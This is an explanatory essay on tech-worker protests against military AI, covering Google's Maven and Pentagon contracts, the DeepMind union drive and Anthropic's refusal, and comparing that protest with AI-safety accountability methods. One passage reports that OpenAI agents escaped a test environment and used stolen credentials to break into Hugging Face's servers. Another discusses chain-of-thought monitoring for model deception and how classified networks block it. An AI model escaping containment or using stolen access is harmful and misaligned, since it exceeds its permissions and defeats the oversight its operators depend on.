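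A related objection is that the protesters don't speak for their colleagues. Only a small minority of Google's workforce signed either letter, but the rest may have agreed, disagreed or never heard of it. *The Pentagon Is Flubbing Its Pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) relied on general polls about patriotism, including a 2018 YouGov survey that found stark differences between the parties. A 2020 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, asked US AI professionals directly. Most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI, and they were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. These results are evidence against any claim that AI workers as a whole rejected the military in those years. They conflict less clearly with the Maven letter, which objected to "warfare technology" in particular, and they are too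 old to show what AI workers think of the 2026 contracts.

### What a company owes its country

Thiel ended the op-ed by accusing companies like Google of talking about the good of the world to "evade responsibility for the good of the country". Luckey and Trae Stephens, another Anduril founder, had appealed to Silicon Valley in the Washington Post a year earlier. Luckey summed up their message as a need for "picking sides" in *I published an OpEd on national security in the Washington Post*, a post on his own site. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska later made the case at book length in *The Technological Republic* (2025), arguing that the technology industry owes a debt to the country that made its rise possible.

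The history behind this argument is sound. Military contracts paid for early work on microwave electronics, satellites and semiconductors, and a Pentagon agency helped create ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an antiwar article by Sarah Lazare for In These Times, recounts the same history.

It is less clear what the debt requires. Taxes are one way for a company to pay it. *How the Pentagon Is Trying to Shame Google and Googlers* (2018), a blog post answering the Pentagon's appeals to patriotism, accepted that military money for basic research such as ARPANET had done immense good, but drew the line at projects meant for battle. It presented this as a personal standard that others need not share. Someone who holds it can still think Google owes the country a great deal. Even if Google does owe military work, that does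 not oblige any particular engineer to do it.

Some people who worry about the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington say the Pentagon should do much of the work to close it. Amy Zegart and Kevin Childs wrote in CISAC's *The divide between Silicon Valley and Washington is a national-security threat* that this would take "a radically different approach from the defense establishment". Patriotic appeals are a weak substitute for that, particularly when an employer has hidden military work from its staff, as Google did with Maven.

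### The left's objections

*Against Tech Oligarchy* is the fullest account from the left of why the movement stalled. Its authors took part in the kind of campaign they criticize. Tan helped organize open letters at Microsoft, and Kickstarter fired Redwine for her part in the union campaign there. Their colleagues at Collective Action in Tech, an organizing group, say the book explains why the movement has fallen into "a state of crisis".

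According to a summary by Tan and Redwine's publisher, the workers protested because their employers had betrayed the progressive values that once defined the industry. As the protests grew, a "new class consciousness" also grew among the industry's billionaire owners, who fired organizers, embraced Trump and began treating workers as disposable. If that is right, letters appealing to executives' values have little force once executives no longer need to profess those values.

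This explains the later defeats better than the victory. Google gave way in 2018 largely because it feared losing engineers, and the letter showed executives how many of them were unhappy. The employees were using power as well as appealing to conscience, but they held that power individually and could use it fully only by quitting. Tan and Redwine's chapters move from public pressure to walkouts, unions and finally a strike, which lets workers withhold their labor together and keep their jobs.

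Critics on the left argue that voluntary principles protect a company's image and last only as long as management wants them. Google's removal of the weapons pledge supports the second claim. On the first, the 2021 study *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* found that companies publicized their ethics boards and procedures but did not publish detailed evaluations of them, so it could not determine whether any project had been stopped on ethical grounds. An ethics review may have influenced one later decision, Google's 2026 withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest.

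Defenders of principles can also point to the union drive at Google DeepMind, which began when Google removed its pledge. One employee remembered joining when the company "really made a big deal about the principles", according to a WIRED interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Although the pledge did not bind the company, it gave staff a shared grievance and a standard for judging what management did next.

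TWC was founded on the idea that cafeteria staff and contractors are tech workers too. That idea leads to another criticism of protests led by engineers, which is that a well-paid minority cannot win alone. Maven is a counterexample, since engineers, who were scarce, won without the contractors. The criticism works better as advice about lasting power, because a company can weaken engineers by hiring more of them or laying some off. Even so, in the clearest case of cooperation, the Facebook cafeteria campaign of 2017, engineers helped service workers, and there is no comparable case of service workers stopping a military contract.

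Lazare objects that the campaigns' targets were too small. She writes that Big Tech "is, in fact, a weapons industry" and cites research by the anthropologist Roberto González, who found that the five largest military and intelligence contracts awarded to major tech companies from 2019 to 2022 were worth more than $62 billion. Google expected $15 million from Maven, about one four-thousandth as much. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the defense side's claim that the industry abandoned the military. Luckey still spoke of a "national divorce" between technology and national security in a Hoover Institution interview in May 2026, although Google and most of its large competitors had signed classified deals by then.

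However, a campaign against the whole business would struggle to identify a specific decision to demand. Employees can ask a company to let a contract expire, and can tell whether it has done so. Lazare herself describes the protesters as a small fraction of the workforce, but says no other part of the American war industry has so much internal dissent. Some campaigns have widened their target. Purge Palantir, for example, works with employees in other industries who want their companies to stop buying from Palantir, so it can threaten the firm's sales without winning over its staff.

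### The DeepMind union drive

The left's main remedy is unions, but only 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to one, according to government figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The most important test of unionizing is at DeepMind's London office, where staff want a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body. They also intend to demand that Google end its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

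In early May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek union recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union for them. The result is weak evidence of support across the office. Fortune reported that there had been no vote among general employees, and the union has not said how many members took part. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, gave management ten working days to respond.

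Google declined the request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a spokesperson told AFP, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters explained that this gave the two sides 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). By November the union was more critical, and John Chadfield, a CWU officer, told WIRED that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

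On November 12 the unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google would be legally required to respect the result. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that the staff would vote "soon", but no report gives a date or says that the committee has accepted the application. A ballot is likely but not certain. The number of staff it would cover is also uncertain. WIRED, which saw the application, put it at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and most earlier reports agree. Steinhorn's figure of 1,200 may be the size of the whole London office.

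Winning the ballot might not get the employees what they want. DeepMind's management argues that a union could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts the company takes. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* gives this some support, since it requests bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays", the subjects that British law covers when the committee orders recognition. Google could agree to discuss more, but it would not have to. A right to refuse certain projects might fit into an employment contract, but it is much harder to see how the unions could force Google to discuss canceling a Pentagon deal. This case shows the reason for the call to "go beyond a narrow focus on labor law" that appeared above *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith's (2026) interview with Tan and Redwine for Truthout.

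A recognized union would still change the employees' position. The ballot would measure support as no petition has, and partly answer the complaint that protesters speak only for themselves. Members could also threaten to strike. Sofia Liguori, who supported the drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. Steinhorn's sources, who all favor the union, say that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. They want recognition now, before the company can claim that automation has made the researchers replaceable as well.

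## Worker protest and AI-safety methods of holding labs to account

DeepMind's union organizers want limits that Google cannot quietly withdraw. AI-safety advocates want the same from every company building advanced models, but their concern is that a model could cause a catastrophe by accident or act against the people running it ("loss of control"). TWC treated every employee as a potential organizer, whereas most AI-safety methods depend on specialists who can interpret test results or draft bills.

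| | Worker protest | AI-safety methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harm targeted | Present military use and surveillance | Severe accidents and loss of control |
| Who acts | Employees in large numbers, sometimes through a union | Safety researchers, outside evaluators, legislators |
| What makes a promise binding | The cost of losing staff; a union contract, if staff win one | Mostly the company's own word; some law in California and the EU |
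| What follows a breach | Petitions and resignations; in theory, a strike | Public criticism and resignations; fines where a law applies |

### Safety frameworks and outside tests

In a published safety framework, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Google promised this kind of openness at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The next spring it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and published a six-page safety summary three weeks later. In a letter that August, a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune (2025). They also complained that the summary lacked detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind answered that it stood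 by its commitments. The lawmakers could not penalize Google, so their letter had less force than the 2018 letter from Google's staff, who could quit.

Companies can also rewrite a framework, as Google rewrote its AI principles. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted in September that Anthropic had removed its pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Anthropic has made safety central to its public image, so voluntary promises seem fragile even at a company that takes their purpose seriously.

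California has made such changes a little harder. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They may still change the framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would not have stopped Google from dropping its weapons pledge, since Google published its reasons for the change.

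Outside testing lets someone other than the company examine the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. Employees who object to Google's classified work have nothing comparable and must argue from the reported wording of a contract. But METR was invited by OpenAI, and evaluators learn much of what they know from the company's own staff.

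### The OpenAI dismissals and whistleblower law

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said in a statement that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain what the three had done.

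Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and it urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

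Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the details of the investigation. Companies need rules about confidential material, and a researcher can break them with good intentions. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the dismissals expose a weakness in outside testing, because a company being evaluated can decide which conversations with the evaluator count as misconduct.

Whistleblower law would help only in part. The California act forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate it. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026.

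California's law and the EU's AI Act offer little to opponents of military AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A Google engineer who learned of a troubling but lawful use of Gemini on a classified network would get little protection from either law and could face prosecution for revealing it.

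Nondisclosure agreements can keep people quiet even after they leave. After resigning from DeepMind, Sofia Liguori broke hers to talk about Google's military work. Her resignation led Google to reverse its position on silencing former staff, according to *'Nice face of the devil'*, an openDemocracy interview (Breese, 2026). That was a real concession, but it concerned what former employees may say and did not change Google's military contracts.

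### Leaving or staying

Several AI-safety researchers had resigned shortly before Liguori. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving systems that could threaten human survival. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left with similar warnings, but this time key employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

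On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the academics' letter against Maven, made a general appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). It argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of shipping the next model. The appeal was also partly a recruitment pitch for LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal to build safer AI, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

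Bengio conceded that insiders have a good reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. They can also do things that outsiders cannot, as Turner did by gathering signatures from DeepMind colleagues. If the most careful people leave, the remaining staff will make the decisions without them. Coxon suspected that many colleagues stayed for a worse reason. He told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that they had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

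Turner thinks people who stay at a company to influence it should be able to point to results. Demis Hassabis once tried and failed to get DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure within Google. He later told his biographer that he had put his energy into "creating real trust" and wanted a seat at the table when safety issues came up. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat when Google negotiated the April contract, which contained no binding concession to the employees who objected, though his presence may have averted something worse. This is a strong objection to executives who justify staying by their influence, but a weaker one to a junior researcher whose work on monitoring could be useful whatever the Pentagon contract allows.

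### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's management set the firmest limit on military AI in 2026. The company's existing Pentagon contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday of that week to accept "any lawful purpose" terms or be labeled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label in March. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Anthropic's Claude models even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but he backed down on the unrelated work.

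Anthropic sued, and in late March a judge temporarily blocked the designation (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). In the order, the judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in early May. The temporary order did not settle how far the law protects a company that refuses such terms.

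Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic in court. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organized a brief in which AI professionals argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. The signers included researchers at OpenAI and 18 people at Google DeepMind, eight of whom Turner had recruited. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not, although Turner had urged its lawyers to. The New York Times reported that the Google employees' signatures added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google. The brief therefore had some effect on the negotiations, but Google still signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

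Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's employees had to force the refusal. The company kept its limits on military use but gave up its pledge to halt development, and outsiders had no way to enforce either promise. The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI, and neither had Google's exit from Maven. Defense startups told Stone that interest from the military had surged. One of them, EdgeRunner AI, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and got it within weeks of the dispute becoming public, though its chief executive could not prove that the two were connected.

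Anthropic's limits were also hard to check. Turner notes that the company's chief executive still did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

Employees may have had more influence at OpenAI. The company had said it supported the same limits as Anthropic, but it signed a Pentagon deal right after Anthropic's refusal. Staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, then apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The boycott and the internal dissent happened at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the employees contributed.

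### Where the two groups meet

In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) contrasted Liguori's reasons for leaving DeepMind with those of researchers who had quit over fears that AI might someday turn against humanity. Liguori objected to contracts that Google already had with the United States and Israel. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle's contrast fairly describes her main reason, but her resignation letter also called racing to deploy "agentic" AI, systems that act on their own, "a terrible idea", and Coxon and Benton would probably agree.

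Turner is an AI safety researcher who studies alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend. Turner began by opposing Google's sales to immigration agencies after federal agents killed two people in January 2026, and the campaign soon widened to the Pentagon deal. Turner judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, so looked for a few people the company could not easily replace and eventually settled on Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, to show him that he would have support.

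Turner took nearly the opposite approach to TWC's and avoided building a large group of senior staff, because management could break it up by offering a few members big retention bonuses. Unions try to solve the same problem by having members bargain together. Neither approach has yet changed a Pentagon contract at Google.

Turner's unused proposal combined employee pressure with formal oversight. A review body would have advised Google on its contracts. Executives could have overruled it, but every override would have appeared in a yearly report to all the company's AI employees. To dissolve the body, executives would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved violations, which would have made it harder to remove than the weapons pledge. The design still depended on Google's chief scientist, Dean, to appoint the members, and he did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the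 body.

According to Turner, Andreas Kirsch, who still worked at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in the essay "Trust is not Governance" about Hassabis's seat at the table. Turner proposes binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Some labor researchers propose similar measures. In an interview for Bansal's *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (2026), Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, suggested board seats for elected worker representatives and policies against military uses of AI.

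Classified networks create a problem for both groups. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, and Turner expects any credible safety case for Google's models to rely heavily on this monitoring to catch deception. Google cannot read that text on a classified network, and Turner argues that the military will not, by default, have staff trained to do so. The employees who wrote to Pichai in April had raised the same problem with detecting misuse. Trained reviewers inside the military, with a duty to report to an independent body, would partly address both concerns.

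So far the two groups have given each other little help. During the Anthropic dispute, Turner asked for support at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who leads its steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to ask the members to vote on a public statement. By Turner's account, neither the vote nor the statement happened, and Bengio's office also declined to make a statement. Russell and Bengio may have had reasons they did not share with Turner.

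Haydn Belfield's 2020 paper *Activism by the AI Community* described both groups as parts of one movement. He attributed the community's successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong demand for a limited supply of AI talent, and called its prospects uncertain because they depended on both. His caution was justified. Top researchers are still scarce, but ordinary engineers have lost much of their bargaining power, and the shared culture has proved less reliable. Hassabis, Dean and other senior figures at Google signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but none of them publicly opposed the company's 2026 deal accepting the Pentagon's terms.
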